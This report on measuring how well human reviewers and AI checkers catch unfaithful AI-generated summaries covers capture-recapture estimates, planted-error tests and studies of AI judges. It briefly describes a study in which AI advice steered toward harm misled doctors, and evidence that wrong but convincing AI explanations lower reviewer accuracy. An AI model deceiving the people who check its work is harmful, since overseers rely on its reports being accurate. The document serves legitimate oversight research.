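Suppose the reviewer fails 5 of the 30 summaries, or 16.7%. If the reviewer catches 60% of unfaithful summaries and never fails a sound one, the estimated share of unfaithful summaries is 28%. If the reviewer also wrongly fails 10% of sound summaries, the estimate drops to 13%. The number of failed summaries is therefore hard to interpret unless someone has measured both kinds of mistake.

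### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each catch 60% of flawed summaries and their misses are unrelated, both miss a given flawed summary 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so together they catch 84%. In the example with 100 summaries, about 3 flawed ones would get past both reviewers, compared with 8 that would get past a single reviewer.

Reviewers tend to overlook the same errors. Suppose half of the flawed summaries contain an obvious error, which each reviewer catches 90% of the time, and the other half contain a subtle one, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer then catches 60% overall. Two reviewers together catch 99% of the obvious errors but only 51% of the subtle ones, or 75% overall, compared with 84% if their misses were unrelated. A third reviewer of the same kind would raise the total to 83%, compared with 94% if the misses were unrelated.

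The benefit also depends on how the organisation combines the verdicts. In the following table, each reviewer catches 60% of flawed summaries and wrongly fails 10% of sound ones. The figures are calculated as if the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated.

| Rule | Flawed summaries caught | Sound summaries failed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 10% |
| Two reviewers, one objection is enough | 84% | 19% |
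| Three reviewers, one objection is enough | 94% | 27% |
| Three reviewers, two must object | 65% | 3% |

A majority vote removes most false alarms but barely improves detection, and can even reduce it. If each reviewer catches only a third of flawed summaries, a majority of three catches 26%. Some research collections still rely on majority votes, including parts of DiverSumm, one of those Zhang and colleagues examined.

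Following up every objection keeps the higher detection rate. A quick check of the source can dismiss the mistaken objections, so there is no need to reject a quarter of the sound summaries.

### Estimating the errors that nobody saw

When two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings suggests how much both have missed. Biologists use the same idea to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If most are, the population is probably small.

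Software engineers have applied the method to people who inspect programs for defects. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, give the basic formula, known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. If one reviewer finds n₁ flawed summaries, the other finds n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

In *STORYSUMM*, the freelancers flagged 35 summaries and the experts flagged 43, with 24 on both lists. The experts therefore caught 69% of the summaries the freelancers flagged. If they caught the same share of all the flawed summaries, their 43 were 69% of a total of about 63 (35 × 43 / 24). The two groups found 54 between them, so the estimate implies that both missed about nine. The freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions then found six more, bringing the number found to 60.

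With small counts, the basic formula can be biased, and it fails completely if the lists have nothing in common. A correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman avoids both problems:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Epidemiologists use it to estimate how many infections go unreported, as in *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020*. For *STORYSUMM*, it gives about 62, with a 95% range of very roughly 54 to 71.

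Both formulas assume independence, meaning that a summary one group has flagged is no more likely than any other flawed summary to be on the other group's list. If both groups find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. For example, if half of 60 flawed summaries have obvious errors and half have subtle ones, with the same detection rates of 90% and 30%, each reviewer finds 36, and 27 are on both lists. The formula estimates a total of 48 flawed summaries, which implies that only 3 remain unseen, but the actual number is 15.

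Reviewers who divide the work cause the opposite bias. If one concentrates on numbers and the other on names, few errors appear on both lists, so the estimate is too high.

*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that use hospital records, explains that testing whether two lists are independent takes at least one further source. In *STORYSUMM*, that source is the group given GPT-4's suggestions, which caught 50 of the flawed summaries. The published counts imply that, of those 50, the experts caught 20 of the 29 that the freelancers had also caught (69%) and 15 of the 21 that the freelancers had missed (71%). These rates are nearly equal, so the experts and freelancers look independent on this test.

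Other figures from Subbiah and colleagues suggest that they were not. The experts caught 13 of the 14 summaries in which all three freelancers had flagged the same sentence, but 11 of the 21 in which only two had. Errors that were harder for the freelancers were apparently harder for the experts too, so 63 is more likely too low than too high. The method also can't detect an error that every group is bound to miss.

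Another reason to expect a low estimate is that the 24 shared cases are summaries that both groups failed, rather than errors that both found. If the freelancers objected to the first sentence of a summary and the experts to the last, the summary still counts as an overlap. An organisation that wants to know how many errors remain should match individual errors.

### When reviewers disagree about the same summary

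Some disagreements between reviewers have little to do with missed errors. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) studied short promotional summaries that a model had written from hotel descriptions. It used an earlier collection in which 30 people had judged each of 120 summaries for invented or contradictory content. Excluding everyone who had overlooked one very obvious invention left 19 to 22 judgements for each summary.

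Even these more careful people often disagreed about whether a summary contained an invention. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore recorded the percentage of people who saw an invention instead of settling on one verdict. A single reviewer's verdict can't show this split. If 12 of 20 people object to a summary, one reviewer picked at random will approve it 40% of the time, and a majority of three will approve it about 35% of the time.

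Reviewers can also object too often. In a second study, Schmidtová and colleagues asked 124 crowd workers to mark the exact words that were wrong, with two workers for each summary. Only 24% passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for passing. Experts checked 60 of the marked passages and found no real error in 32 of them. False alarms were more common for longer hotel descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers marked whatever they couldn't quickly find in them. The experts thought only two of the 28 real errors were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or serious damage to the company's reputation.

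In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) examined how many crowd workers it takes to reach a stable verdict. Two people from their laboratory labelled the 140 sentences of 50 news summaries and agreed on a final answer for each. The team also collected labels from 14 crowd workers for every sentence and combined them with a statistical model that gives more weight to reliable workers. With three workers, the combined labels agreed substantially with the laboratory's. Agreement levelled off at nine workers, with a kappa of 0.74.

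Nine is therefore a reasonable number for untrained workers, and three is a minimum. But the errors in those summaries were often crude. One summary said that Prince George, then a small child, was due to give birth. Subtler errors may take more workers, or better-trained ones, to find. The levelling off also shows that adding workers didn't resolve the remaining disagreements with the laboratory's labels. Some of these may have come from mistakes that most workers shared, and others from mistakes by the laboratory.

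More reviewers help when people disagree because some of them overlooked something, but they don't settle a disagreement about what counts as support. The instructions in *Real-World Summarization* give examples of both. In the first, a summary places Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, a 15-minute drive from a hotel in Istanbul, and anyone who notices this will call it an error. The second is whether an attraction 10 km from a hotel is "close". Two people can read the description carefully and give different answers, and asking a hundred more would only show how many people hold each view.

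A clearer rule can settle some of these cases. In a pilot for *FEQA* (2020), workers disagreed about whether a sentence saying that Chelsea beat Chelsea 5–3 was faithful. The researchers then had workers first decide whether a sentence made sense, which separated nonsense from false but meaningful statements. For hotels, a company could define "close" as within 2 km.

An organisation can find out which kind of disagreement it has by showing each objection, with the relevant passage, to the reviewers who approved the summary. Those who say "I missed that" made a detection error, and their answers should be included in the detection rate. Those who still approve the summary after seeing the passage disagree about the standard. The organisation should report these disagreements separately and write a rule for the next round. Some reviewers will give way just to be agreeable, so it helps to collect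 answers anonymously and in writing.

### More reviewers or more summaries?

More reviewers are useful when the organisation has to decide whether a particular summary is safe to use, because checking other summaries won't show whether this patient's discharge letter omits an allergy. A second reviewer is most valuable if the first is likely to miss something serious and the second works differently, for example by starting from the source. The second reviewer could be an AI checker.

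To estimate how often a model makes errors, it is usually better to review more summaries than to review each one more times. Suppose the organisation can pay for 60 reviews, each with a 60% chance of catching an error if the summary has one, and nobody finds an error. If 60 summaries get one review each, the 95% upper limit on the share of summaries with errors is about 8%. If 30 summaries get two independent reviews each, it is about 11%. This agrees with Steen and Markert's advice to collect one judgement on each of many summaries.

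But a larger sample doesn't correct for missed errors. If 20% of summaries are flawed and reviewers catch 60% of those, the share they fail will approach 12% as they check more. The estimate becomes more precise but remains too low. The organisation therefore also has to measure what share of flawed summaries reviewers catch.

Having two people review some of the same summaries can help with this, since the overlap shows how much each person misses. But a usable overlap requires many flawed summaries. If 20% of summaries are flawed and two independent reviewers each catch 60% of the flawed ones, only about 7% of summaries will appear on both lists, so the organisation would need about 140 summaries to get ten in common. It would need many more for a model that makes fewer errors.

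A rough estimate may still be enough for a decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger suggest comparing the share of defects found with the organisation's minimum, and inspecting again if the share is too low. In one of their examples, inspectors find 20 of 30 defects and the minimum is 57%. If the inspectors underestimate the total by 20%, they get 24 and seem to have found 83% of the defects instead of the true 67%, but both figures are above the minimum. Because these estimates tend to be too low, an organisation that faces more serious errors should set a higher minimum.

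Beyond a certain number, additional reviewers are also not worth paying for. In a software experiment cited by El-Emam and Laitenberger, two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. Checking summaries may differ from inspecting software, but if the third and fourth reviewers have the same training and instructions as the first two, they will probably miss many of the same errors.

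### Measuring detection with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer's detection rate is to plant known errors among the real summaries. In *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023) used a similar method to build a test for models. They verified a small set of summaries by hand, then generated many edited versions of each. Annotators found the edited versions fairly easy to judge, with agreement of about 0.9.

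An organisation can do the same on a small scale:

1. Two people check a set of summaries against their sources until they are satisfied that each one is sound.
2. Someone who won't take part in the review changes one thing in each of half the summaries and leaves the rest alone.
3. The reviewer gets all of them, mixed with ordinary summaries and without any sign of which is which.
4. The share of altered summaries that the reviewer fails for the right reason is the detection rate, and the share of unaltered ones that the reviewer fails is the false-alarm rate.

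The right reason matters because a reviewer who fails an altered summary over a harmless phrase hasn't found the planted error.

Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If the reviewer catches 12, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%. If the reviewer then finds no flaws in 30 ordinary summaries, the upper limit on the flaw rate could be anywhere from 12% to 24%, depending on the true detection rate. With 100 planted errors and 60 caught, the interval for the detection rate narrows to between 50% and 69%. A small organisation could reach 100 by planting a few errors every month and combining the results.

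The method's main weakness is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, as they may have been for Krishna and colleagues' reviewers. Laban and colleagues deliberately made their edited summaries easy for people to judge. A reviewer who catches 90% of swapped names could still miss most dropped conditions.

The best errors to plant are therefore ones the model has actually made, preferably including some that an earlier reviewer missed. For the drug trial, someone could change "wants a further trial before any decision" to "wants a further trial before approval", or delete the side effects from a copy of H. The organisation should calculate a separate detection rate for each kind of error, because an average depends on the mix of errors planted.

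Planted errors should also be fairly rare. A reviewer who finds something wrong with every second summary will read more suspiciously than usual, so the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. It is fairer to tell reviewers that tests may occur, without saying when. The organisation also needs to keep a list of the altered summaries and remove them after the test, so nobody sends one to a patient.

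## Can an AI checker catch what the reviewer misses?

An organisation can use planted errors to test an AI checker (a model that judges summaries or points out possible errors) as well as a person. A checker doesn't get tired, so it could make a good second reviewer, but much depends on how the organisation uses its output. For Summary A of the drug trial, there are three options:

- The checker gives a verdict, "unfaithful", and the organisation accepts it.
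- The checker suggests an error, such as the missing age limit, and a person decides whether the suggestion is right.
- The checker shows which sentence of the trial report each statement seems to come from, and leaves all the judging to the reviewer.

### Letting the model decide

A user can give a general language model the source and the summary and ask whether the source supports the summary. Developers have also trained smaller models, usually called detectors, for this one task.

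Bao and colleagues built *FaithBench* to test such checkers on hard cases. They ran five checkers on summaries by ten models and had people label 660 of the summaries, focusing on those where the checkers disagreed. They then scored twelve checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed summaries caught and the share of sound summaries passed. A checker that approves everything scores 50%, as does a coin toss. The best checker, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 58%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45%.

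These scores are low partly because of how the researchers chose the summaries. If five checkers split three to two over a summary, at least two of them must be wrong, so the five used in the selection could not all do well. But the seven that weren't used in the selection, including GPT-4 Turbo, did little better. Length wasn't the problem either, since half the source passages had between 106 and 380 words.

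All twelve checkers date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The five models that Zhang and colleagues used as judges were newer but small. Judgments from the largest, Qwen3-32B, differed from a human annotator's on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, while those from Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. The models were judging ordinary summaries rather than hard cases, so the figures don't show how much checkers have improved since *FaithBench*.

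Wording can influence a model's verdict, as it does a person's. Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* describes a 2026 study that tested 20 models with false medical claims. The models accepted the claims about 9% of the time in casual language and 46% in formal clinical language, such as a discharge note. They had to rely on their general knowledge, so a checker with the source in its prompt may be harder to mislead, but style could still affect it.

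AI judges may also favour text that sounds like their own. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026) describes a comparison by Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University, who had Claude Opus write reviews of 124 academic papers that people had already reviewed. GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review to the human one in every pair. Three former journal editors preferred the AI review 87% of the time, but they saw only ten pairs, so they disagreed with GPT-5.5 in only about four judgements. This is weak evidence of bias.

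Self-preference is a model's preference for its own output. In the 2026 comparison by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, the human summaries' lead shrank when the models' ratings of their own summaries were included. An organisation can avoid this by never letting a model score its own work. AI judges don't always prefer machine text, though, as the judges in that study rated human texts about research papers as more informative.

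### Flawed labels as the standard

Developers usually rank checkers by how often they agree with human labels. This is circular if the checker is meant to find what people miss.

Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are flawed, and a human reviewer catches 12 of them and approves the other 88 summaries. A perfect checker would flag all 20 and agree with the reviewer on only 92 summaries. A checker that flagged the same 12 as the reviewer would agree on all 100, so it would rank first on agreement despite missing eight flawed summaries.

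Zhang and colleagues raise this objection because they suspect reviewers often approve summaries that are mostly right. If so, an equally lenient checker will score better than a strict one. They add that models trained on the reviewers' labels may learn to be lenient too.

One remedy is to have someone compare the summary with the source wherever the checker and the reviewer disagree. In the example, this would show that the perfect checker was right in all eight cases. It would not reveal errors that both missed, but planting errors in the summary can.

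### Suggesting errors to a person

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested whether a model's criticisms help people find flaws in summaries. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, trained a model both to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise summaries of this kind. Reviewers then looked for flaws in three types of summary:

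- ones that the model had written;
- ones that a person had written honestly;
- ones that the same person had written with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw.

Half the reviewers of each type worked alone. The others saw up to eight suggested criticisms, each with the model's estimate of how helpful it was, and could accept a suggestion with a click and then edit it. Reviewers had no time limit. The source texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words.

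Reviewers found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time with AI suggestions, compared with 27% without. They also found about 50% more flaws overall and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many were omissions, but reviewers also found more of the serious errors.

The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the reviewers' objections were valid. They accepted 71% of objections from reviewers with suggestions and 73% from those without, so the suggestions didn't noticeably lower the quality of objections. But reviewers with suggestions raised more objections in total, so they also raised more invalid ones, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2.

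Even with help, reviewers missed the deliberate flaw more than half the time. This can happen because the model doesn't point out the flaw or because the reviewer rejects the suggestion. An organisation that runs its own trial should count these cases separately, since a better model would mainly reduce the first. Reviewers edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they accepted. They may have left the rest unchanged because the wording was already good, or because accepting a suggestion took less effort than thinking about it.

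*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) shows how people's judgments are affected when the model helping them is wrong. Eighty crowd workers decided whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Each worker judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help. ChatGPT's explanations, which came with a verdict, were right for 78% of the claims. Some claims are harder than others, so the table also splits the results of the groups that never saw the explanation by whether it was right.

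| What people saw | Correct when the explanation was right | Correct when the explanation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages and 59% with neither. Explanations were much quicker, at one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Many said that it looked convincing or that they knew nothing about the subject. Those who resisted a wrong explanation had often noticed that it contradicted itself, and better models may make that mistake less.

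If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, explanations would help reviewers more than passages whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. Current models could probably reach that rate on such claims. But the remaining errors would be harder to notice, because many reviewers would make the same ones. People might also trust a better model more and reject its mistakes even less often.

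Doctors can follow wrong AI advice too. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 doctors received AI advice on written cases. The doctors made harmful choices in 49.4% of the targeted decisions when researchers had steered the advice towards harm, compared with 2.0% without the steering. Only two doctors detected the manipulation. Deliberate deception is a harsher test than ordinary mistakes, and the doctors were choosing treatments rather than checking summaries.

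A wrong suggestion can cause a false alarm, as it did for the freelancers in *STORYSUMM*, and a wrong "no errors found" can make a reviewer stop looking. Reviewers can guard against both by recording their own verdict before they see the checker's. Neither Saunders and colleagues nor Si and colleagues tried this, so it is uncertain how much it would help. Asking the model to argue both sides is less promising, because in Si and colleagues' experiment it reduced the damage from wrong explanations but also removed much of the benefit of right ones.

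### When the checker also wrote the summary

If a model misreads the sentence stating the committee's position when it writes Summary A, it may misread that sentence again when it checks A, and so approve the error.

The same model can still find some of its own errors, because recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, one model wrote both the summaries and the suggested criticisms, which helped people find more flaws in the summaries. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their criticisms of their own summaries were more often helpful.

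The researchers then compared how well a model could tell good summaries from poor ones with how well it could explain what was wrong. The results suggested that models left relevant information out of their criticisms, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models. A reviewer should therefore ask the model for an overall rating as well as a list of errors, and check the summary again if the rating is low but the listed errors are all minor.

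Using a different company's model should reduce shared errors, but it won't remove them. Zhang and colleagues' five judges came from three developers. Even when all five flagged the same sentence, a human check didn't always confirm the error.

### Linking statements to the source

A source-linking tool searches the document for sentences close in meaning to a statement in the summary. Some tools instead have the model add citations as it writes. Either way, the reviewer can go straight to the linked passage.

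A passage can resemble a summary's statement without supporting it. Suppose the summary says "Readmissions fell from 20% to 15% with the new drug", but the trial report adds "in patients under 65". A tool would probably find the right sentence in the report, but a reviewer who checks only that the numbers match will miss the error.

A tool can also fail to find the relevant passage. Si and colleagues' search software returned ten paragraphs for each claim, but these contained all the evidence needed for only 81.5% of claims. People were less accurate when some of the evidence was missing.

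There is little evidence that links make reviewers more accurate. Highlights made almost no difference to the accuracy of Krishna and colleagues' freelancers. Bao and colleagues gave their annotators a tool that highlighted source sentences similar to any phrase they selected, and even experienced annotators still missed errors. These results don't rule out a benefit, because the freelancers made few mistakes even without highlights, and Bao and colleagues did not test annotators without the tool.

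Citations may even make a wrong explanation more persuasive. In the last row of the table above, people saw ChatGPT's explanation with citations to the passages beside it. When the explanation was wrong, they judged the claim correctly 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. Those given the explanation spent 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read the passages too. With 16 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to add an explanation to the links.

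A tool could also mark every source sentence that has no match in the summary, which would reveal omissions that links from the summary to its source can't. For Summary C, it would mark the sentences about the older patients, the two hospitals and the maker's payment. The reviewer would then decide which of these matter.

### 96% against 27%

AI checkers did much better on medical manuscripts. According to the Polish technology site Geekweek, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California tested 15 models on the manuscripts from a 2008 study of peer review, in which researchers had planted errors such as faulty randomisation. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors and the weakest model found more than half, while the human reviewers in 2008 had found 27%. Rust's team published the result as a preprint in 2026, before peer review.

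*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes the earlier study, in which a journal gave 607 reviewers three reports of clinical trials, each with nine major errors, and they found 2.6 on average. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the weaknesses of peer review, adds that each report also contained five minor errors and had between 418 and 522 reviewers.

Nobody had asked these reviewers to list every error. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw could recommend rejection and stop there. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The models could also draw on current standards for clinical trials, some of which were not in common use in 2008.

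The number of errors also matters. If a reviewer independently has a 29% chance of noticing each of nine errors, the reviewer has a 95% chance of noticing at least one. So most of the reviewers in 2008 may have had a good reason to reject the manuscript. But a summary often contains only one error, and a reviewer who misses it will approve the summary.

Still, people stopping early can't fully explain the human result. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* mentions another test, in which 68% of reviewers failed to notice that an invented manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. This error is the closest equivalent to an unfaithful summary. Unsupported conclusions were also the problem the models flagged most often when Rust's team gave them unaltered papers.

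The models might have seen the 2008 manuscripts in training, so the team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The models had no internet access, and the best result was 99%. But the models also reported flaws in 14% to 29% of the versions without planted errors. Some of those may have been real flaws in the published papers.

Real errors can be much harder to find than planted ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers with 91 errors that had led to a correction or retraction, and no model scored much above 21%. Those models were older than Rust's, so the kind of error isn't the only reason they did worse. Dycke and Gurevych, in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, also found that AI reviewers overlook logical errors.

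Reviewing a manuscript also differs from checking a summary. A model that knows how a trial should assign patients to treatments can spot a faulty procedure from the manuscript alone. But no general rule requires a summary to mention an age limit, so a model can catch that omission only by comparing the summary with its source. The comparison could make the task easier, since the source contains all the evidence, or harder, since the texts may differ by only one word. The models also had no part in writing the manuscripts, whereas a model that checks a summary may misread the source in the same way as the model that wrote it.

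How useful a checker is depends on which of these results is closer to its performance on summaries. Suppose 5 of 100 summaries are flawed and the checker wrongly flags 14% of the sound ones, or about 13. If it catches 96% of the flawed summaries, a person has to examine about 18 flags, most of them false, but fewer than 1% of the unflagged summaries are flawed. If it catches only 21%, almost 5% of the unflagged summaries are flawed, which is hardly lower than the 5% rate without a checker.

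An organisation can test this by giving the checker and its human reviewers the same summaries, altered to contain errors. It should record which errors each misses, because a checker that catches only 40% of them but finds the dropped conditions people overlook may be more useful than one that catches 80% but misses the same errors people do.
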